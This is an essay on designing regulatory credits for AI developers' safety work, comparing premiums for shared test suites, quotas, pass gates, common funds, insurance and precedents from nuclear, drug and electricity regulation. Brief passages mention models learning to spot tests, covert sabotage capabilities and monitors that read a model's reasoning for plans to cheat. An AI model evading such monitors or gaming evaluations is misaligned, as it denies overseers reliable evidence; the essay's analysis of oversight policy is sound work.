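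| At most 40 credits from shared work | 22.2 | 60 | 82.2 |
| Separate quotas of 40 and 60, counted at cost | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| A gate that takes 30 units of own-model work to pass | 38.9 | 30 | 68.9 |

With no limit on credit for shared work, 55.6 units of it earn all 100 credits, and the developer need not test its own models. Few companies would stop testing entirely, since they have commercial reasons to test, but the obligation would no longer require them to. A developer with a strong tools team would favour having no limit, as would any developer that wants to spend less. So might someone who believes that a good shared test suite prevents more accidents at the other four companies than deeper tests would prevent at the company that built it. That belief is reasonable for a danger nobody can yet test for, but much less reasonable once a decent suite exists.

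Capping credit for shared work at 40 of the 100 credits still requires each developer to do 60 units of work on its own models. The cap suits a developer with little talent for building tools, because it can earn all 100 credits on its own models. It also suits a regulator that wants simple accounts, and the European limit on super-credits for cars is a precedent.

When credit for shared work is capped, the premium may only reward work developers would have done anyway. In the earlier invented example, a developer under a flat rule spent 22 units on shared work and 78 on its own model, because it got some benefit from each. At a weight of 1.8, those same 22 units already earn the full 40 credits, so the developer does no more shared work and can cut work on its own model from 78 units to 60. The regulator would have done better with no premium. At this weight, the premium can increase shared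 work only if the cap is more than 1.8 times what developers would have spent on it anyway.

The regulator could fix this by raising the cap to 72 credits and the obligation to 132. The developer would then spend 40 units on shared work and 60 on its own model. Separate quotas for the two kinds of work give the same result more directly, without a weight.

Quotas appeal to people who care most about the total gain and distrust multipliers. In the invented example, the five developers together gain 131 from one developer's work under the quotas, before costs, compared with 123 under the flat rule, 120 with the 1.8 weight and no limit, and 119 with the 40-credit cap. These figures don't include gains to the public. The quotas also cost the developer more than the cap or the unlimited premium does.

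A developer without a tools team would dislike quotas, with some justification, because it would have to produce 40 units of shared work whether or not anyone wanted them. Much of that work could duplicate its rivals' tools. A developer with an excellent idea for a suite would have no reason to produce more than 40 units. The regulator also has to choose the split, and 40 to 60 is only a guess. The most efficient mix in the example was 59 to 41, but that calculation left out the public's stake in own-model tests.

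A quota on own-model work also gives little protection if a developer can pay to avoid it. If the payment were 0.5 per missing credit, the developer in the example would do 28 units of own-model work and pay for the other 32.

### What it would take to run a gate

Under a gate, shared work counts only after the developer's own models have passed a set standard. Because the gate depends on results, the amount of work a developer must do on its own models varies with the state of those models. If passing takes 30 units of work, the developer can earn the other 70 credits with 38.9 units of shared work. If it takes 75, the remaining 25 credits require 13.9 units of shared work. A developer whose model needs 100 units or more to pass has no use for shared credits that year.

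People who worry mainly about the release of a dangerous model would favour this rule, as would developers confident in their models. Large companies already require models to pass internal checks. OpenAI, for example, introduced an alignment evaluation that could block employees from using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, can continue. It calls a full safety case "an aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

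As that concession suggests, the main weakness of a gate is that somebody has to set the standard. Suppose the regulator had required a rate below 5% on Anthropic's sandbox test. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 would have passed, and Sonnet 5.5 would have failed at 5.1%, even though a 0.1-point gap is well within chance. Relying on a single test also risks the trade-off that Jain described. A developer could pass a test of staying within limits by training its model to give up sooner, or could end up with a model that is better at spotting the test.

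A gate also gives A a reason not to look for faults, since finding one may lose A its shared credits for the year. The regulator should therefore have outsiders run the tests, and should hold credits back until the model passes instead of cancelling them. A developer unsure of passing will still value shared credits at less than their full weight. If A sees a 70% chance that its credits will count this year, a weight of 1.8 is worth 1.26 on average. If the chance is below about 56%, shared work is worth less than own-model work at a weight of 1. This is useful because it gives a developer in doubt about its model a reason to put its people on that model.

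ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the group behind the 25% tax credit proposal, describes a government system that could run such a gate. The government would check whether a developer's safety framework meets minimum federal standards and whether the developer follows it. One team would test models, and another would inspect the company's practices, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. ARI wants both because tests can reveal a dangerous ability that the company did nothing about, while inspection can reveal that the company never ran its tests. Inspection is also the best available way to measure care, because an examiner who sits in on the work can notice that a team is rerunning old tests, which an invoice would not show.

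Under the blueprint, the standards could never fall, and the government could require every developer to adopt stronger measures once one developer had demonstrated them. If the same standards served as the gate, A's best work this year would make the gate harder for A to pass next year. A might accept this because the gate would also become harder for its rivals.

The AI Futures Project would go beyond a gate on credits. It prefers a regime, once the government is ready for one, in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company's operations and that risk may not exceed a legal maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. AI Futures Project staff note that this rule would reward precautions that a fixed compute share does not, such as withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer but more expensive design. They also admit that it would keep near-term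 risk low without necessarily encouraging research with later benefits, and that companies would pressure the assessors.

A risk limit and a credit for shared tools have opposite weaknesses. The limit makes A look hard at its current model but gives it no reason to build a suite for the other four, while the credit rewards A for building the suite but gives it no reason to look hard at its own model. A regulator could therefore combine a modest own-model quota, which A can't meet with shared credits, with a gate on the use of those credits. The quota would protect own-model testing in years when the gate was too easy to pass, and the gate would catch a developer that used its 60 units badly.

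### One approved argument, with conditions for each plant

Unlike any of these rules, American nuclear regulation connects a particular shared tool to the tests that make it useful. A reactor vendor or an industry group can write a topical report, which sets out a method or safety analysis that many plants could use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the report once and, if it agrees, publishes an evaluation with limitations and conditions. A plant's owner can then rely on the report in its own application, but must show that the plant falls within the limitations and meets the conditions. The NRC checks this without reviewing the general argument again.

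Leak tests at nuclear plants show how this works. A plant's owner periodically pumps air into the containment building around the reactor and measures how much escapes. The test is expensive, and owners could wait up to ten years between tests. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, proposed extending the limit to fifteen years, and the NRC accepted the general case in 2008. To get the extra five years, each owner still had to show that its own risk calculations were good enough and that the longer interval would add little risk at its plant. One criterion was that the chance of the containment failing in a severe accident should rise by no more than about 1.5 percentage points.

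A control protocol would fit this pattern well. Suppose A designs one in which a second AI reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm if it finds a plan to cheat. The regulator could approve the design on the condition that each user shows its own model to be monitorable. OpenAI uses that term for how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In its example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. B could then adopt A's protocol by measuring how monitorable each of its own models is.

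The credits could be divided as suggested earlier for control protocols, with the premium going to A's general report and a weight of 1 to B's proof that it meets the conditions. A's later instalments for use by rivals would count only rivals that had completed such a proof. A would then gain from writing conditions that others can check with little effort, and nobody would earn a premium for a protocol that rivals had adopted without testing it on their own models.

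Anthropic already does something similar within the company. According to thezvi, the system card for Mythos 5.2 presents the alignment argument as a list of changes to the claims in the August report. Greater covert capabilities weakened the first claim and parts of the third and fourth, but not enough, in Anthropic's view, to change the conclusion. The other five claims were unchanged. thezvi likes the format but fears that Anthropic will rely on an argument for too long, because it can accept each small change on its own.

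The NRC's conditions offer some protection against this, because an owner knows in advance when the general argument stops applying. An AI regulator could likewise require A to state which result would end a claim, such as a given success rate on tests of hidden sabotage. The regulator would need to review the conditions much more often than the NRC does. Reactors of one design change little for decades, whereas Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 differed twelvefold on one test within the same year.

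### Tools approved for a stated use

A shared suite can also do harm by reassuring the developers that borrow it. B might run A's suite, score well and skip the deeper tests that the suite was never meant to replace. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way of limiting this risk with drug development tools, which include biomarkers (measurable signs of health or disease, such as a protein in the blood), questionnaires and other measures of how patients feel or function, and animal models. Once the FDA qualifies a tool, any drug company may rely on it without proving its worth again, but only within a stated "context of use", which sets out how a company may use the tool and for what purpose.

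For example, polycystic kidney disease makes the kidneys swell and eventually fail. In 2016, the FDA qualified total kidney volume, combined with a patient's age and kidney function, for selecting trial patients whose disease was likely to progress quickly. That qualification did not allow a company to present smaller kidneys as proof that its drug worked, because using the same measurement for that purpose needed different evidence.

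A regulator could similarly qualify A's suite for comparing how often models bypass restrictions, using the standard scaffold and a named judge, and state that a good score does not show that a model is safe enough to launch. The evidence on how well suites carry over between models supports this distinction, since rankings held up better than levels. B could then cite the suite for the comparison but would still have to provide its own evidence that its model is safe enough to launch.

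The FDA's record shows that a qualification procedure can be slow and approve few tools. From its first qualification in 2008 to the middle of 2025, the agency qualified eight biomarkers, the last of them in 2018, although it had about 60 projects in the programme. Its programme for patient questionnaires and similar measures had qualified seven out of 86 by the early 2020s, and those seven took about six years on average. Drug companies often avoid the process by asking the FDA to accept a measure within a single drug application, which is faster and doesn't help their competitors. Consortia have done much of the work on general qualification, as one would expect when the benefits go to everyone.

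Six years is almost five times as long as CORE-Bench lasted. An AI regulator that took close to that long would qualify only tools that no longer worked. Instead, it could start with a narrow context of use, such as one danger and one standard set-up, and decide within a couple of months on the evidence A already has. It could then widen the context as other developers report how the suite performed on their models. The qualification should lapse when the suite expires, so that B can't keep citing a good score from a test that no longer works for its models.

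## Credit for a developer's own projects or payment into a common fund

AI developers could pay for shared tools together, as drug companies did through consortia that worked on measures anyone could use. If a suite serves all five developers, the regulator could charge each of them 8 units and have an independent body commission it for 40. The regulator would then not need a credit weight, a measure of spillovers or an estimate of what A would have done anyway. Crediting A's own projects is worth the trouble only for work that this common fund would do badly.

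### What an independent body can do

A fund would avoid the duplication that a premium can cause, because it would buy only one suite. The suite would also be less likely to make A's models look better than they are, because A would not choose the questions.

An outside builder may see more of the industry's models than any developer can. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) considers this a potential shortfall. A developer has good reason not to show a competitor a model it hasn't launched. But METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its risk report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

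The companies still decide who gets such access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. Six METR researchers are on the highest tier, with company laptops and the right to publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still ask them for narrow redactions. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish. A law that set up a compulsory fund could also require developers to give access to whoever the fund hired.

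Some work is hard to commission even with good access. An oversight protocol for coding agents depends on how a company's engineers use those agents, and A's staff see every day where the monitoring fails. Skilled people are also scarce outside the companies. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money METR has raised. A fund that suddenly received payments from five developers might have few teams to give the money to.

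### The funds that exist

The industry already has a small common fund. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a pool of more than $10 million, set up in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners. The fund has made two rounds of grants. The second, in December 2025, gave a total of more than $5 million to 11 groups, selected from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

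The fund has produced tools that every developer can use. One is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* presents as a way to test whether models could help malicious people do dangerous virology work. But the fund is slow compared with how quickly a benchmark can become outdated. It requested second-round proposals in late 2024 and announced the grants about a year later, and the CORE-Bench benchmark lasted only fifteen months.

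The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is larger. It began in summer 2025 with £15 million, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. By February 2026 it had over £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At the time, the government expected a second round that summer. The institute's project page, *The Alignment Project*, now lists applications as closed and says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

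In 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors, committed about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND for tools that all leading developers could use to test their systems before release (RAND, 2024).

All this money is voluntary and mostly comes in single rounds, which suits new research better than upkeep. A common body can take on upkeep if it has a steady income. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, plans to keep updating a shared framework on jailbreaks as people discover new ones. An annual levy would give a fund a steady income.

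A levy would also make the fund's evaluators more independent, because A couldn't punish an evaluator by withholding money it was required to pay. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small and could come to depend on the companies whose products they evaluate. They cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it. Their alternative is a model like Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865. The AI Safety Fund only partly solves the problem, because the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies being evaluated, has managed it since the previous manager closed.

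### The price of paying

Suppose the regulator lets A either build a tool or pay for the credits it lacks. A suite that costs 40 units to build earns 72 credits at a weight of 1.8. If the suite is worth 10 units to A, its net cost is 30 units, or about 0.42 per credit. A suite worth nothing to anybody costs A the full 40 units, or about 0.56 per credit.

If paying costs less than 0.42 per credit, A pays, and the good suite isn't built unless the fund commissions it. If paying costs more than 0.56, a developer with no better ideas left will build the worthless suite to avoid paying. Between those prices, A builds the good suite and pays instead of building the worthless one. The price of 0.5 used earlier is in this range.

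The price range is narrow and depends on what A gains from its own tools, which the regulator can't observe. No price will deter A from claiming credit for a project it would have done anyway, because that project adds nothing to its costs, so auditors still have to catch such claims.

The earlier invented example, with an obligation of 100 credits and a weight of 1.8, shows how one developer would divide its money depending on the price. The figures are rounded.

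| Price per missing credit | Shared work | Own-model work | Paid to the fund | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 18 | 14 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 20 | 19 | 48 |
| 0.4 | 14 | 23 | 20 | 58 |
| 0.5 or more | 40 | 28 | 0 | 68 |

As the price rises, the fund's income rises and then drops to zero, so a regulator that wants both a well-funded common body and developers who build tools cannot set the price very high. At a price of 0.4, the five developers together do about 71 units of shared work and pay the fund about 102, for a total of 173 units, compared with 200 at a price of 0.5. The smaller total could still produce more, because the fund would not commission the same suite five times.

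At a price of 0.5, A also earns two credits for every unit of money it pays into the fund, more than it would earn by spending that unit on a suite. A still prefers to build a good suite because it gets some use from it. But payment should replace only shared work, or A could pay instead of testing its own model.

### Donated compute

Developers could also contribute compute, as the AI Futures Project proposes. Donating it to nonprofits can relieve a shortage, since few of them can afford experiments on large models. The Alignment Project's funders offered researchers up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to DIGIT.

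Nonprofits could use only a limited amount of compute, however. If a company spent $10 billion a year on compute, 5% of it would be worth $500 million, about 14 times the Alignment Project's whole first funding round. Without many more researchers, most of that compute would sit idle or go to experiments chosen because they use a lot of chips.

Developers could also overvalue what they give. Suppose A donates access to its models with a list price of 40 units, but serving it costs A only 10. If the regulator awards 40 credits, each credit costs A 0.25 units, which makes donating much cheaper than building a suite or paying. Donating chips that sit idle at night, or old chips that A was about to replace, would raise the same problem. The regulator should count donated compute at A's actual cost, and only once the recipient has used it. It should also let the recipient spend the donation with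 another provider, because a nonprofit that runs all its experiments on A's machines may hesitate to publish bad results about A.

### Paying through an insurer

Trout's proposal for compulsory insurance would create a common fund in a different way. The insurance would cover only specific catastrophic risks, with limits of perhaps $2 billion or more for each of the few leading developers. Trout would bar companies from using captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so the developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer they owned jointly. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies form a joint underwriting association to pool the risk.

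Either body would have a reason to pay for shared research. An insurer with competitors may lose the benefit of finding a way to prevent accidents, because rivals can offer the safer customers lower premiums. A single insurer for all five developers would keep the savings. It could require safety measures as a condition of cover, and a mutual could borrow engineers from its members. In American nuclear power, plant owners can buy a policy from the industry's mutual only if they belong to the inspection institute set up after Three Mile Island, and the institute's inspections affect their premiums.

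After talking with insurers, Trout expected premiums of 6–10% of the limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120–200 million a year. If the insurer put a tenth of this into research, the premiums from five such developers would provide $60–100 million a year, far more than the AI Safety Fund has ever had.

But the mandate doesn't fix that share at a tenth. Trout expects an insurer to fund tests for dangerous capabilities and methods of controlling untrustworthy agents, but not speculative ways of building safer AI that have no bearing on its customers' existing products. If the law made developers liable only when they fell below industry standards, a single insurer might prefer those standards to stay low. Pricing the risk would also be difficult. The regulator could give credit for what the insurer can show it spent on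 shared research, but should give none for the rest of the premium, which buys protection for the developer.

### Brazil's electricity research obligation

Since 2000, Brazilian law has required electricity companies to support research through both a common fund and their own projects. Large generators and transmission companies must devote 1% of their net operating revenue to research. Distributors owe a smaller share because part of their 1% goes to energy efficiency. Since 2004, 40% of the research money has gone to a national science fund, 40% to projects that the companies choose, and 20% to the energy ministry for planning studies. A generator with net operating revenue of 10 billion reais therefore owes 100 million and decides how to spend 40 million of it.

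Brazil's electricity regulator, ANEEL, lets companies start projects without its approval and assesses them at the end. For years it judged each one by its originality, applicability, relevance and reasonableness of cost. If ANEEL rejects some of the spending, the company has to return that money to its research account with interest. The regulator therefore doesn't have to judge plans, and the company bears the risk of a weak project. Under more recent rules, the results of a company's whole portfolio count for more.

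Reviews of the programme, including one by the government research institute Ipea, credited it with building ties between utilities and universities but found few patents and commercial products. The evidence on cause and effect is weak because the law covered nearly every large utility at once. Many utilities also recover the charge through electricity prices, so they have less reason than an AI developer would to care whether the research is worth its cost.

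For years the government froze much of the national fund's money to meet budget targets, until Congress restricted the practice in 2021. Another law that year diverted money from companies' own projects, taking unspent balances and up to 30% of new project money to hold down electricity bills until the end of 2025. An AI safety fund would need legal protection against both freezing and diversion, and so would any money that developers set aside for later projects.

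### Almond advertising in California

California's almond industry lets each company choose between its own projects and a common pool, but gives less credit for a company's own projects. Under a federal marketing order, handlers (the companies that process and sell almonds) pay the Almond Board a charge on every pound. The board spends the money on research and on generic advertising, which helps every seller. A handler can recover part of its charge by advertising its own brand.

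From August 2019 the charge was 3 cents a pound, and handlers could use this credit to offset up to 60% of it, or 1.8 cents. The board credited two thirds of what a handler spent on approved promotion, so a handler had to spend 2.7 cents a pound on its own advertising to recover the full 1.8 cents. Each dollar of advertising cost the handler 33 cents after the credit, so the handler gained if that advertising was worth more than 33 cents to its own business. The discount has the same logic as a premium for shared safety work. Brand advertising mostly helps the brand's owner, so it earns less credit per dollar than money paid into the pool.

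The economists John Crespi and Richard Sexton estimated that the board's promotion returned several times its cost to almond growers. Their estimate supports the common pool, but it does not show whether two thirds is the right rate for brands.

The credit rules also suited some businesses better than others. A handler that sold almonds as ingredients to food manufacturers had no consumer brand to advertise. Several such handlers sued over an earlier version of the rules, and in 1993 a federal appeals court held that the programme violated their freedom of speech. A 1997 Supreme Court decision upholding compulsory advertising for other California fruit later weakened that ruling. Developer E might make the same complaint if it had no tools team and could satisfy the obligation only by paying, while A earned credits for work that improved its reputation.

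### Who certifies the credits

Somebody has to decide whether A's suite meets the conditions and how many credits it has earned. The forum writer Mark proposes a self-regulatory body for AI developers, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would fund it and a government agency would supervise it. Each member company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and the companies would lend staff to help write audit rules. The body could pay market salaries, which government agencies often can't.

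Member companies would be poor judges of credits, because each loses when a rival earns them easily, and all gain if they agree to be lenient with each other. Industry money and expertise are still useful for writing technical standards. A public regulator, or independent directors with no company votes, should award the credits, using outside engineers who have no competing tools and do not hope for grants from the fund. The fund should pay these engineers on a fixed scale, so that no developer pays its own certifier.

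### Joint projects and double counting

If A to E build the 40-unit suite together and each claims its full cost, they collect 360 credits for 40 units of work. A public register with one entry per project prevents this. The entry would record the audited total and what each developer contributed, and the developers' credits could not exceed the weight times that total. At a weight of 1.8, the five would share 72 credits, or 14.4 each. (Dividing credit between the parts of a joint product, as opposed to its funders, is the harder problem discussed earlier.)

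If the fund grants A 20 of the 40 units, A should get credit only for the other 20, because the developers that paid into the fund already have credit for the 20 it granted.

Joint projects also need a smaller premium, and one whose cost all five developers share needs none, as noted earlier. More generally, suppose k of n identical developers share the costs equally and decide together. One more unit of spending brings the partners k·b′, where b′ is the benefit to each developer, so they spend until k·b′ = 1 − wλ. Combining this with the condition for an efficient mix, n·b′ = 1 − λ, gives:

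w = (1 − k(1 − λ)/n) / λ

With five developers and a shadow cost λ of 0.5, the weight is 1.8 for a developer working alone, 1.6 for two partners, 1.4 for three, 1.2 for four and 1 for all five. If every project had a weight of 1.8, a full consortium would spend too much on shared tools and too little on each member's own models. Because the weight falls with each added partner, developers have slightly less reason to invite another, so the regulator should check that they are not leaving one out just to keep a higher weight.

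### Selling credits for a free tool

Developer A can give its suite away and still sell the credits for it, because the credits are a separate record of work done. Suppose A has an excellent tools team, spends 80 units on shared work and earns 144 credits. It could sell some of them to Developer E at 0.5 each. A would get money for a tool that brings in no fees, and E would avoid building one it had no talent for. The price of paying into the fund would cap the price of credits, because buyers could pay into the fund instead.

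In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph suggests tradable permits for computing power rather than credits for research, and recalls that prices in Europe's carbon market crashed early on because governments issued too many permits. Emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47%, after regulators tightened the cap. Carbon markets also suffered from questionable offsets. Giving safety credits too much weight would have the same effect as issuing too many permits. A few cheap projects could flood the market, the price would fall, and nobody would have a reason to build anything better.

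Outside nonprofits might want to sell credits too. If METR and RAND could sell credits for tools that philanthropists had already paid for, developers could buy those credits and cut their own work by the same amount. The donors' $38 million would then pay for the developers' obligation, so only work without other funding should qualify for credits.

A should not be able to sell credits for testing its own model, since those tests provide no assurance about E's model. The almond board avoids the question of whether credits can be sold by crediting only the handler that did the advertising. For shared AI tools, it seems worth allowing a limited market in which A can sell only credits it has already earned, so that E does not lose them if A later neglects the suite.

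### What competition law lets rivals agree

Joint projects require agreements between competitors, and American antitrust law treats some such agreements as illegal whatever their purpose. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers and, usually, restrict output. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks most joint safety testing and information sharing would probably pass that test.

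The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research more protection by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to research and testing that competitors do under contract. Partners that notify the authorities can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. A joint evaluation suite would fit well within the act. The act does not protect agreements that restrict how partners sell their products, or exchanges of price or marketing information that the project doesn't need. Five developers could therefore contract to build a suite and share its technical results, but should not use project meetings to discuss launch dates.

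Agreements about the pace of development are much riskier. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Developers under a legal minimum for safety research would not need such an agreement, because each would owe its share to the regulator rather than to its rivals.

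Officials see little need for an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. In September 2026 he said that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance or a business review letter. In such a letter, the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan.

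The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies began seeking comments on new guidelines in February 2026, closed comments in May, and had issued no replacement two months later. Guidance would not stop consumers or rivals from suing, but a court might find it persuasive.

Sharing technology can be a way to avoid competing. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that an agreement to share pollution-control technology had helped them delay it, since none could gain an advantage by developing a better device first. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. Five AI developers with a joint test suite could similarly agree that none of them would build a tougher test. Their contract should therefore leave each of them free to build rival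 tools, and the regulator should keep giving credit for any that improve on the joint suite.

A shared test can also shut out a competitor. If A to D wrote a suite that the regulator required models to pass before launch, they could choose tasks that their own models handled well and E's did not. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a rival can launch. The joint project should be open to E on the same terms, and its members should have no say over the pass mark.
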